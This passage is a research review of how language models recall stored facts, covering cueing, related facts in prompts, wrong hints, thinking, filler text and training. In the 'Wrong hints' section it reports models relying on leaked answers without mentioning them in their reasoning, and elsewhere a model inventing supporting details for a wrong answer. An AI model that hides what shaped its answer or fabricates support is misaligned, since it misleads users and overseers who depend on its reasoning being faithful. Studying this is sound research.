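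Choosing the candidate with the highest overall probability raised accuracy to only 52.2 percent. Beam search, a standard method that follows several continuations at once, reached 53.0 percent. Choosing by confidence in the continuation alone lowered accuracy to 45.7 percent, because it discarded more correct answers than it corrected errors.

The model has to continue the correct start more confidently than the start it already prefers. On questions where its own first character was wrong, it continued the correct character more confidently than a typical alternative 82.7 percent of the time, but more confidently than its own choice only 39.9 percent of the time. The crossed-cue test was much easier because it compared the correct start with another start the model was unlikely to choose.

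First-token cueing shows that many errors depend on how the answer begins, but it can't fix them on its own, because someone has to know the answer to supply the cue. Sok and colleagues suggest taking possible starts to the answer from an outside source, such as a search engine, but they have not tested this.

### Related facts in the prompt

A related fact seems more practical, since a system could look one up without knowing the answer. *Prompting Large Language Models with Partial Knowledge for Answering Questions* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions that require two facts, such as in which year the team owned by Tom Gores won the championship. A model has to identify his basketball team, the Detroit Pistons, and then the year they won their title.

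They took the facts from knowledge graphs, databases that store each fact as a triple, such as "Tom Gores, owns, Detroit Pistons". For each model, they kept only the questions it answered wrongly three times in a row. They removed every triple that contained the answer. To check that the model already had the remaining facts, they asked it three times whether each one was true and kept only the facts it accepted every time.

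Here are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 446 questions from ComplexWebQuestions:

| Fact added to the prompt | Example | Questions then answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The first of the two steps | Gores owns the Detroit Pistons | 39.2% |
| Another fact about the team | The Pistons' mascot is Hooper | 37.0% |
| Another fact about the owner | Gores founded Platinum Equity | 34.1% |
| What kind of thing the subject is | Gores is a sports team owner | 33.4% |
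| A similar fact about someone else | RB3, LLC owns the Greenville Drive | 16.4% |

Four other models also improved on these questions. But on a second dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, no kind of fact corrected more than 9 percent of the failures for any of the five models.

The accuracy without a fact is zero because of how Yan and colleagues selected the questions, so the gains are hard to interpret. A model that gets a question right one time in five has a 51 percent chance of failing three times in a row (0.8³), and it would still have a 20 percent chance of success on a fourth attempt, even without a cue. The researchers report no fourth attempt without a fact. They also changed the prompt when they added a fact, telling the model that the fact might awaken knowledge in its parameters and that it should combine the two.

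The small differences within the table support the same conclusion. Naming the Pistons gives the model half of what it needs to answer the question, while calling Gores a sports team owner adds almost nothing to the question, yet the results are only 6 points apart. Perhaps almost any mention of the right subject helps the model recall more about it, or perhaps much of the gain came from the new instruction and the extra attempt. The lower figure for facts about someone else suggests that content made some difference, although an unrelated team may also have distracted the model.

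A second experiment by Yan and colleagues avoids the selection problem because it included questions the models could already answer. They had a model identify the kind of thing each question was about, such as a person or a country, and added that to the prompt. The benefit was mostly small, and it was not reliable. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 51.3 to 53.9 percent on one dataset, from 32.8 to 42.7 on another and from 37.9 to 38.6 on the third. For Llama 3.1 70B, it rose by 9 points on one dataset and fell by about 3 on each of the other two.

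Adding more facts could make the model much less accurate. In this experiment the graph contained nothing about the subject of the question, so some of the added facts were about other subjects, and some gave the right subject a detail that belonged to another. Including all of these facts in the prompt lowered the 8B model's accuracy on the first dataset from 51.3 to 37.0 percent. A standard retrieval method, which adds the facts that look most similar to the question, lowered it to 25.9 percent.

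### When removing the answer is not enough

Filtering out triples that name the answer prevents the most obvious leakage, but a cue can reveal an answer without naming it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, measured this on 158 Chinese puzzles, which were altered versions of familiar ones. They gave the model the answer and had it write out a line of reasoning, then used that text as a cue in versions with more and more of the answer removed. The averages below are for the five models tested under all five conditions.

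| What the model received with the puzzle | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The answer | 89.5% |
| Reasoning that includes the answer | 77.0% |
| The same reasoning with the answer blanked out | 57.9% |
| The same reasoning without any sentence that reveals the answer | 46.5% |
| Nothing | 28.6% |

With the answer blanked out, accuracy was still 29 points higher than with no cue, and it was 18 points higher when the sentences that revealed the answer were also removed. Some of that gain presumably came from reasoning steps that were useful in themselves, and puzzles don't test stored facts. But a cue can still contribute this much after a filter has removed the answer's name.

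The problem is harder to avoid when a model writes the cue. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to add facts to an incomplete graph and had a second model, whose parameters stayed frozen, answer from the result. For each question, a retriever first collected up to ten triples, excluding any that contained the correct answer. The trained model then added triples that might connect them. Its reward depended only on correct formatting and on how closely the frozen model's answer matched the right one.

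If M₀ is the frozen model, q the question, c the incomplete graph and I the added triples, Ying and colleagues count a success when:

M₀(q, c) is wrong, and M₀(q, c + I) is right

On three datasets of multi-step questions, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B rose from 24.4 percent with the graph alone to 31.3 percent with the added triples. For Qwen3 8B, it rose from 26.4 to 33.2 percent. Since only I differs, the added triples must have caused these gains. The triples helped much more when the model writing them had been trained. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen2.5 7B scored 27.2 percent with the graph alone, 27.6 percent with triples from an untrained copy of itself, and 33.1 percent with triples from a trained copy. Training also raised accuracy from 24.2 to 30.0 percent when there was no graph to start from.

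The design shows that the triples caused the improvement, but it doesn't show that a related fact helped the frozen model recall the answer. Ying and colleagues describe the answer filter only for the triples that the retriever collected, so the trained model could apparently add a triple that contains the answer, such as "Detroit Pistons, won, 2004 championship". In that case, the trained model would have recalled the answer and the frozen model would only have had to copy it.

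Ying and colleagues also asked where the added facts came from. GPT-4o judged that between 80 and 96 percent, depending on the model, could not be derived from the retrieved graph, and they attribute these facts to the model's parameters. But invented facts can't be derived from the graph either, so they took correct triples that the trained 7B model had written and hid the last part of each. That model recovered 35.2 percent of the hidden parts, while frozen models with up to 72 billion parameters recovered less than 27 percent. The comparison favours the trained model, since it had written all of these triples.

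Training on about 14,000 questions could also have taught the models new facts, but tests on other datasets make this less likely to be the whole explanation. After training on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 7B went from 12 to 32 percent on Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions. On three sets of single-fact questions, the two models gained between 0.5 and 2.4 points in five of the six comparisons and 8.8 points in the sixth. If the method mainly helped the models recall hard-to-reach facts, single-fact questions should have improved more consistently. Much of the gain may come from writing down the intermediate step.

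### Context that crowds out a stored fact

Relevant and accurate text can also stop a model from using what it knows. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, asked six models about individual facts and kept the facts each model got right. They then wrote questions that required one of those facts, added other text to the prompt, and included "unknown" as an answer option. In a simple example, the text says that Z-man was born on Earth, and the question is what shape his birth planet is. The model has to recall that the Earth is round.

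On questions of this kind about invented species, Llama 3.1 70B chose "unknown" 24 percent of the time with no text and 63 percent of the time with text that supplied the missing half. It almost never chose "unknown" when the prompt contained both facts. Nobody can know anything about an invented species, and Cheng and colleagues found that models made inferences from the species' names, so part of the text's effect was to suppress guessing. Even so, the model usually declined to answer when it had the fact it needed and a text explaining how to use it.

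Irrelevant text gives a cleaner test, since the model needs only the fact it has already recalled. GPT-4o chose "unknown" for about half of these questions, even though the instructions told it to combine the text with its own knowledge. The rate fell to 13.5 percent with stronger instructions to rely on what it knew, and to 0.5 percent when it was told to write down its own knowledge first, so it evidently had the fact all along. Models may treat a prompt that contains a passage as a reading exercise, in which answers should come from the passage. Cheng and colleagues suspect that training encourages this, because its examples call for an answer either from a text or from memory, and seldom from both.

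When the text contradicted a stored fact, most of the models answered with the stored fact less than 10 percent of the time. Cheng and colleagues treat this as a weakness, but users often want a model to follow the text. A model that relied on its stored facts over a recent article would give outdated answers about things that had changed since its training.

These results are dated, since all six models are from 2024. The effect varied widely among them. When given irrelevant text, OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering, chose "unknown" only 6 percent of the time.

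### Wrong hints

A misleading cue can be a proposed answer rather than something that looks like reference material. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) added proposed answers, some correct and some wrong, to mathematics and logic problems and attributed them to either a professor or a leaked document. On the mathematics problems, some of the professor's hints gave a sum that worked out to the proposed answer instead of stating it. The study tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash on 100 problems from each of four datasets.

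On GSM-Hard, a set of school-level problems with awkward numbers, both models were right about 68 percent of the time without a hint. The wrong hints had very different effects:

| Wrong hint | GPT-4o | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Professor, plain number | 72.7% | 44.9% |
| Professor, sum with two operations | 52.0% | 31.3% |
| Professor, sum with four operations | 40.0% | 29.8% |
| Leaked document, plain number | 68.0% | 73.9% |

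Hints that gave a wrong sum did more harm than hints that gave a wrong number. Working through the sum may lead the model to follow the hint's calculation, or the sum may look more like part of the problem. The professor's plain number misled Gemini but not GPT-4o, and the leaked number misled neither. The wrong hints did much less harm on MATH-500, where both models were more accurate to begin with.

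Marioriyad and colleagues also had a model check whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. With the four-operation sums, GPT-4o lost 28 points of accuracy on GSM-Hard and mentioned the hint in 39 percent of its replies, while Gemini mentioned it in 93 percent. A model that rarely mentions the hint is not necessarily hiding its influence, because the rate includes replies in which the model ignored the hint. For example, GPT-4o never mentioned the professor's wrong number on GSM-Hard, but there is no sign that it followed that number.

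The clearest cases of models using a hint without acknowledging it involved correct hints. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, a leaked answer raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 17.5 to 70.8 percent, but only 3 percent of its replies mentioned the leak. GPT-4o must therefore have relied on the hint without mentioning it in roughly half of all its replies. Wu and colleagues found similar behaviour in ten reasoning models from 2025. When given the correct answer, the models referred to it in 7 to 40 percent of their replies. So a researcher cannot rule out answer leakage just because a model's reasoning doesn't mention the cue.

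### What makes a cue help or harm

A correct cue can still lower accuracy. Sok and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 8B the first letter of the right answer as a separate token, and accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points. Given "G", for example, the model answered Gore Vidal instead of George Carlin. It normally writes "George" as a longer token, so a lone "G" steered it towards names that it would begin with a single-letter token. When they instead let the model choose any token that began with the right letter, its exact-match accuracy rose by 10.5 points. The effect of the cue depended on its form, much as "meat" failed to help people recall STEAK when they had studied it with "knife".

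A cue's effect also depends on what it leaves the model to do. Given only the first token of an answer, the model has to produce the rest from what it has stored or can guess. A passage may look like a complete source, and a proposed answer is something the model can adopt. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the instructions could undo much of the harm without any change to the passage, so the instructions for using a cue can matter as much as its content.

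We still lack several comparisons that would show whether a cue helps a model access what it knows or leaks the answer. Sok and colleagues did not try first-token cueing on facts that the models could not have learned, which would show how often the first token is enough to guess the answer. Models trained on invented people would suit this test well. Tests of related facts need a control with the same prompt and number of attempts, but with no fact or an unrelated fact of equal length. It would also help to pair each related fact once with its own question and once with a similar question about someone else.

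It is also unclear how far the first-token results extend to the strongest models. Sok and colleagues tested open models with at most 72 billion parameters, all of which answered without reasoning first. A model that reasons first may already have reached an answer before the first answer token, so a cue at that point could come too late or conflict with what the model has just written.

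## Letting the model write before it answers

A model has an obvious reason to write something down before answering a question that combines two facts. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three large open models with reasoning switched off correctly answered only 37 to 64 percent of two-step questions, although they knew every fact involved. Thinking before answering also helps models with one-step questions, such as which company makes the Volvo B58, even though there is only one fact to find and no series of steps leads to it.

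### Reciting before answering

The idea predates the models that companies now train to think. *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (2021) had a language model write statements relevant to a question, guided by a few human-written examples, and then added the statements to the question. The method set records on three tests of common sense.

*Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar method to factual questions. Its models recited a passage about the subject from memory, then answered with the passage in view. The paper gives the example of a student asked for the tenth decimal of π. Hardly any textbook states that it is 5, but many print 3.1415926535, so the student can recite the digits and read off the last one. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li's models could apparently give a birth year only after giving the month and day.

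On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, recitation raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Codex from 31.5 to 35.8 percent and that of Google's PaLM 62B from 25.8 to 28.7 percent. The comparison gives recitation an advantage, because its scores came from a vote among answers based on 20 recited passages, while the ordinary prompt had one attempt. The passages also helped in ways other than supplying an answer to copy. With two other models on TriviaQA, about 12 percent of attempts produced a right answer that the recited passage did not contain.

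### Which facts thinking recovers

Calderon and colleagues asked all 13 of their models the WikiProfile questions again, this time with thinking. Some models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had been trained to think. The researchers prompted the others, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3, to reason before answering.

In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20 percent of the facts it had not encoded. The table gives figures for six models. The last column shows, of the encoded facts a model missed without thinking, the share it recalled with thinking.

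| Model | Kind of thinking | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but still not recalled | Share of misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Trained | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | Trained | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 64% |
| GPT-5 mini | Trained | 43.5% | 20.3% | 19.0% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Trained | 45.0% | 19.2% | 26.9% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 34% |
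| Gemma 3 27B | Prompted | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 21% |

So even in the two strongest models in the table, 11 to 12 percent of the facts were encoded but could not be recalled. The figures also slightly overstate how much thinking helps, because models sometimes fail to recall a fact when they think that they recall without thinking, and these profiles still count that fact as recalled.

Calderon and colleagues report that thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. Thinking added 20.1 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro on facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 11.3 points on facts from the most visited. It added 19 points for GPT-5 on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

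But weak areas also have more room to improve. Gemini 3 Pro had failed to recall 36.7 percent of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 15.4 percent of the popular ones. Thinking recovered a smaller share of the missed rare facts (55 percent) than of the missed popular ones (73 percent). For GPT-5, thinking recovered a little over 70 percent of the missed facts in both directions.

### Recall, inference or more varied answers

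Calderon and colleagues believe that thinking helps a model find a fact it has stored, but consider two other explanations. The first is that thinking makes the answers more varied. A model that gives the same wrong answer in all eight attempts might, with thinking, give several different answers, two of them correct. That would raise the chance of at least one correct answer without making the model reliable.

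The models trained to think became more reliable. The number of questions they got right in nearly all eight attempts rose, which more varied answers cannot explain. When three of the Gemma models were prompted to think, they got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently, so more varied answers may explain most of the change in their results. Training a model to think might account for the difference between the two groups, but the Gemma models are also smaller and differ in other ways.

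The other explanation is that the model infers the answer. A model that has not encoded where Oasis first played might infer it from the facts that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands performed. Calderon and colleagues argue against this explanation because thinking recovered so few of the facts the models had not encoded. But they acknowledge that a model that never learned a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

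The argument is weaker still because a fact counts as known only if the model answers all four questions about it correctly. The model may already answer three correctly for a fact it has encoded and need only one more, whereas it will usually fail all four for a fact it has not encoded. Thinking could then recover more of the encoded facts even if it worked by inference in both cases. For the strongest models, the comparison also rests on very few unencoded facts, only about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro. The evidence against inference is much weaker than the evidence against varied answers, which is good, at least for models trained to think.

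### Meaningless text

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) changed what the model had written to test how thinking helps. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B because each can answer with thinking on or off, so both conditions drew on the same stored facts. They took 1,000 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions. The EntityQuestions sample covered the same four hard-to-guess kinds of fact as the earlier *Inside-Out* study.

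For each question, they drew 100 answers with thinking and 100 without, then computed pass@k for every k up to 100. Thinking raised scores for all three models on both datasets, and the gap often widened as k increased. For Qwen3 32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at high k. If thinking had only made already likely answers more likely, extra attempts without thinking should have closed the gap. More varied guesses could also widen the gap, but they would be less useful on EntityQuestions and would not explain why the models did better even on a single attempt.

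Gekhman and colleagues sum up each pair of curves in one number, Ω:

Ω = Σ k × (onₖ − offₖ)/offₖ ÷ Σ k, with k running from 1 to 100

Here onₖ and offₖ are the pass@k scores with and without thinking. Values of k above 70 receive half of the total weight. Weaker models had higher values of Ω, which Gekhman and colleagues take as a sign that these models have more knowledge they cannot reach. But Ω measures relative gains, so a rise from 10 to 20 percent counts five times as much as one from 50 to 60 percent. A model that starts low can therefore get a high Ω more easily.

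Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones. This suggests that breaking questions into steps was not the main source of the gains, although there were too few complex questions for a precise comparison.

Writing before answering may help only because it gives the model more computation, whatever the words are. A model that writes 500 tokens before its answer runs through its layers about 500 more times than one that answers at once. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced what Gemini 2.5 Flash had written with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer from that.

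| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one answer per question | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row leaves out 25 of the SimpleQA-Verified questions and 39 of the others, so the comparison is approximate. Still, most of the improvement in single answers did not require the model to write anything meaningful.

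Some of this gain could come from the thinking mode itself, if training had made the model better in that mode. To check, Gekhman and colleagues compared the longer version with one that included the sentence only once. The longer version did consistently better, so length matters. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, performance improved only until the input reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

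*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found a similar effect in open models, including two whose training did not include reinforcement learning to teach them to think. Filler made of dots, numbers or letters improved their results on tasks such as recalling two numerical facts and adding them. The filler had to come after the question, because these models process text from left to right and can't work on a question before they reach it.

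### Related facts

Meaningless text did not fully match real thinking over the whole range of pass@k, so Gekhman and colleagues examined what the models wrote while thinking. For simple questions, the models rarely wrote out a derivation. They listed possible answers, described searches they could not run, and recalled facts about the subject. The researchers suggest that recalling these facts makes the answer easier to recall, an effect they call factual priming. They compare it to spreading activation, the theory in psychology that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve.

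They tested this in several steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted every self-contained fact from what the model had written.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash removed facts that only repeated the question.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed any statement that linked the correct answer to the question, and did the same for the answer the model had actually given.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered again with only the remaining list, either in place of its thinking or as part of the prompt with thinking off.

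As a control, the model received meaningless text about as long as the list of facts. The facts worked considerably better than this text in both versions and recovered most of the pass@k gain from thinking. On EntityQuestions, a short list worked as well as the full original text.

The filter in step 3 left in some mentions of the answer. For example, if the question asked for a book's author, the right name could remain in a fact about another book. Gekhman and colleagues therefore tried a stricter filter that removed every fact containing the answer. The benefit shrank but remained well above that of meaningless text. Any hints left in the list also came from the model's own thinking, whereas a related fact supplied by a researcher can add information the model never had.

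In one example, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash who the tenth king of Nepal was. With thinking off, it answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then removed the statement about the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list with thinking off, and it again answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text instead, it named the seventh king.

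*Thinking to recall*, a Google Research article about the study (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026), describes the first nine kings as a "semantic warm-up" for the tenth. But the list also rules out nine wrong answers, including the seventh king, and shows the model where in the sequence to continue. Reciting the digits of π helps in the same way. The model still has to supply Birendra's name from memory, but listing the kings is closer to working through a sequence than to priming.

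The wider results are ambiguous in the same way, because a list of true facts can prime an answer, narrow the choices or supply a step towards it. Meaningless text controls only for length. Comparing with accurate facts about a different subject would show how much the results depend on the facts being related to the question.

In another of their examples, the content of the model's thinking seems to have contributed nothing. Asked when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking. Its thinking only restated the question and planned a search. Repeating "Let me think." also produced 2018, but writing it once did not. This is a single case and the two answers are only a year apart, so the result could easily be luck.

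A prompt can specify what kind of related facts a model should recall. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) asked models what medical codes stand for, such as 57.95, the replacement of a urinary catheter. When they prompted DeepSeek-V3 to work down through the classification, from the chapter to the range of codes to the procedure, its accuracy rose from 54 to 72 percent. With a general request to explain its answer, it scored 63 percent. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason, scored 78 percent without such help and gained almost nothing from the classification prompt. The questions were multiple choice, so recalling the chapter may sometimes have been enough to eliminate the wrong options.

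### When the model recalls something false

A model that writes its own cues can write false ones. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check every fact extracted from 100 attempts at each question. They excluded attempts that contained no facts or facts Gemini could not verify, and compared the rest.

| | All recalled facts true | At least one false |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers, SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
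| Right final answers, EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Much of this difference could arise because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. To account for this, Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. They plotted the success rate with a false fact against the rate without one, and fitted a line. They reasoned that the slope would be 1 if false facts made no difference. It was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

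That is weaker evidence than it appears. Some of the success rates came from as few as ten attempts, and random error in the rates on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line, so the slope could fall below 1 even if false facts did no harm. The average difference within each question would be more informative, but it would not show that the false fact caused the wrong answer, because a mistaken idea at the start of an attempt may produce both. Changing one true fact to a false one and letting the model continue would test that directly.

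The association may be useful whatever its cause. Choosing only attempts that contained facts and no false ones would have raised accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 percent on EntityQuestions. But checking the facts requires a search engine, and a system with a search engine could often look up the answer directly. Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding accurate intermediate facts during training instead.

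Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, give an example of a model growing more confident in a wrong answer as it reasons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was asked when a researcher received an honour from an AI association. It declined to answer after a little thinking, but with more thinking it went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong, and invented supporting details along the way.

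Across 14 models, Zhao and colleagues found that longer thinking did not consistently improve accuracy on questions answered from memory. It often increased the share of wrong answers, by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b. The increase for gpt-oss-20b came mainly from attempting more questions, since 95 percent of its new errors were on questions it had declined to answer with less thinking.

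These results are compatible with those of Calderon and colleagues, who compared thinking with no thinking. Zhao and colleagues mostly compared more thinking with less, and they note that switching it on can still help. They also explain why there must be a limit:

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

A trained model's response cannot carry more information about the correct answer than the model itself does, however long the model thinks. For example, if training left no trace of when a researcher received an honour, thinking can produce only a guess. This limit does not prevent a model from recovering a fact it has encoded.

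### "Think step by step"

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested whether prompting can improve the thinking of models that already think before they answer. They added "think step-by-step" to questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and MATH, a set of competition math problems. Each cell shows accuracy before and after adding the phrase.

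| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.1 → 61.2% | 30.7 → 32.0% | 80.9 → 80.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 55.1 → 56.1% | 28.0 → 28.7% | 85.8 → 84.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 12.7 → 12.8% | 7.4 → 7.6% | 64.9 → 64.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.8 → 91.5% | 57.0 → 58.1% | 90.4 → 91.6% |

The phrase raised all eight scores for factual recall, by an average of 0.8 percentage points. It lowered three of the four mathematics scores, though only Olmo's drop was statistically significant. Ma and Hewitt conclude that models trained on mathematics already reason well about it, but do not do their best reasoning when they need to recall a fact. GPT-5.2 gained slightly more on mathematics than on either set of factual questions, which does not fit this account. The phrase had much less effect than thinking itself. Turning thinking off in the three open models lowered their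 scores on the factual questions by an average of 6.9 points.

Ma and Hewitt then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B to recall facts. The model wrote several attempts at each TriviaQA question, and training made the attempts that ended in a right answer more likely. The share of answers that exactly matched an accepted one rose from 36.5 to 63.6 percent, but much of that gain came from the model learning to answer in a short phrase. On a looser measure, which first picks the answer out of the response, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 70.0 percent. It also rose by 4.2 points on Natural Questions and by 2.1 on HotpotQA, which asks multi-step questions. The 0.6-point gain on SimpleQA could be due to chance.

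The training did not produce noticeably better reasoning. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model wrote Rudyard Kipling's name immediately. The trained model's thinking was only slightly longer on average, at 107 tokens instead of 94, and Ma and Hewitt found that it often reached the right answer earlier. Accuracy on MATH also rose, from 80.9 to 83.9 percent. Training on trivia questions is unlikely to have taught the model algebra, so some of the improvement may have little to do with memory.

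### Better access or new facts

A model that improves on trivia after training on trivia may have learned new facts. Ma and Hewitt do not report removing test questions that ask about the same facts as the training questions. Gains on other datasets make memorized answers a less likely explanation, but those datasets can also overlap with TriviaQA.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) removed such overlaps in *Beyond Reasoning*. They also told their models to answer without thinking first, so the training could not work by improving the models' thinking. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2 to 46.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 34.6 to 49.6 percent for Qwen2.5 72B. The three smaller models also improved on TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, but not on SimpleQA, where they had started at 5 percent or less.

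To see where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among the questions in the Natural Questions dataset that a model first got wrong, training corrected about 52 percent of those with 9 to 16 right answers in the sample, but only 6 to 13 percent of those with none. After training, the models did as well with one or two attempts as they had with 16 or 32 before, but with 256 attempts the original models nearly caught up. Training had mostly taken right answers that the models already gave occasionally and made them the most likely ones.

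The overlap check makes it unlikely that the training supplied the test answers. The models still may not have stored all of them, because an answer that appears in 10 of 128 samples may be a plausible guess. Training could also teach a model what kind of answer a dataset expects, but the improvement carried over between datasets with different styles of question, which suggests that this doesn't explain all of it.

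Zhang and colleagues separated the two possibilities in another way. They took facts that Qwen3 8B had failed to give in three attempts. They trained it on those whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large collection of text, and tested it on those that appeared often in the collection. The test facts were of different kinds from the training facts, so the model could not do better on birthplaces, for example, just from practicing on other birthplaces.

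Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the common facts from zero to 10.1 percent, while training directly on the correct answers to the same questions raised it to only 1 percent. This gap also helps to rule out lucky fourth attempts as the explanation, because they would have raised both scores. Repeatedly sampling answers, keeping the correct ones and training on those reached 9.6 percent, so the reward method was not essential. A single round of this reached 2.4 percent.

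This is the best evidence that training can improve access to facts a model already has, although the collection of text only approximates Qwen's training data. Qwen still could not recall about nine in ten of the common facts, and the experiment cannot show how many of those it had stored.

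## Everyday advice that overlooks a precondition the model knows

Most of the questions so far were about a fact, or something that follows from one. Someone who asks whether to walk or drive to the car wash wants advice, and the model has to consider, without being told, the precondition that the car must be there to be washed.

### One question, 53 models

The question appeared on Mastodon, a social network, on 15 February 2026. Within days, Opper, a company that gives customers access to many developers' models, published Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* on its blog. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning, and 42 of the 53 chose to walk.

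Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five models always chose to drive, 33 never did, and the other 15 varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times out of ten. In some answers it explained that the car has to be at the car wash, and in others that 50 metres takes less than a minute on foot.

The models' reasoning did not always match their choices. Perplexity's Sonar first chose to drive, arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the next ten attempts it made the same argument but chose to walk every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that an automatic wash would require the car but still recommended walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car was at home.

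When the survey company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, only 71.5 percent chose to drive. Some of the others may have answered carelessly or assumed that the car was already there. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that some social media users dismissed the question as unclear. In the same article, Chris Hay, an IBM scientist, says the models that fail are typically small or have thinking switched off. Wunderlich's results only partly fit this. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it, but Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice and Sonar Reasoning Pro never.

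### How the answer changes with distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how much the precondition affects the choice, even when a model gets the answer wrong. In the September 2026 revision of *The Model Says Walk*, they tested seven open models from the Qwen and GPT-OSS families. They didn't let the models write anything. They started each reply with "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

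s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means walking is more likely than driving, a negative score means it is less likely, and zero means the two are equally likely. The scores are natural logarithms, so a score of 2.3 means walking is about ten times as likely as driving.

The researchers calculated this score for 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. As a control, they did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car. If the precondition determined the answer, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance. If it had no effect, the scores for the two errands would be the same.

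The results fell between these extremes. For every model, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both errands, but the car-wash scores were lower. Here are five of the models:

| Model | Score for car wash, 10 m | Score for coffee shop, 10 m | First prefers driving to car wash | First prefers driving to coffee shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km |
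| Qwen3 14B | +11.8 | +17.8 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3 32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | Never |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

At 10 metres, Qwen3 32B gave walking about 4,400 times the probability of driving for the coffee shop and about 130 times for the car wash. The errand greatly reduced the preference for walking, but the model switched to driving only at 2 kilometres, although the car has to be at the car wash at any distance. It seems to have treated this requirement as one consideration among several, which a short enough walk could outweigh.

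GPT-OSS 120B preferred driving to the car wash even at 10 metres, so it would pass an ordinary test. But its two curves differed by 2.5 on average, one of the smallest differences among the seven models. It got the car wash right because it only slightly preferred walking to the coffee shop, and a small shift towards driving was enough to reverse that preference.

The precondition may not explain the whole shift toward driving, because the mention of a car wash alone could make "drive" more likely. Asking about buying a gift card at the car wash, which doesn't require bringing the car, at the same distances would show how much of the shift comes from the precondition.

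The score also doesn't always predict a model's free-form answers. GPT-OSS 120B preferred driving under all six wordings of the question that Li, Zhang and colleagues tried, but in Wunderlich's test it chose driving in only one of ten attempts.

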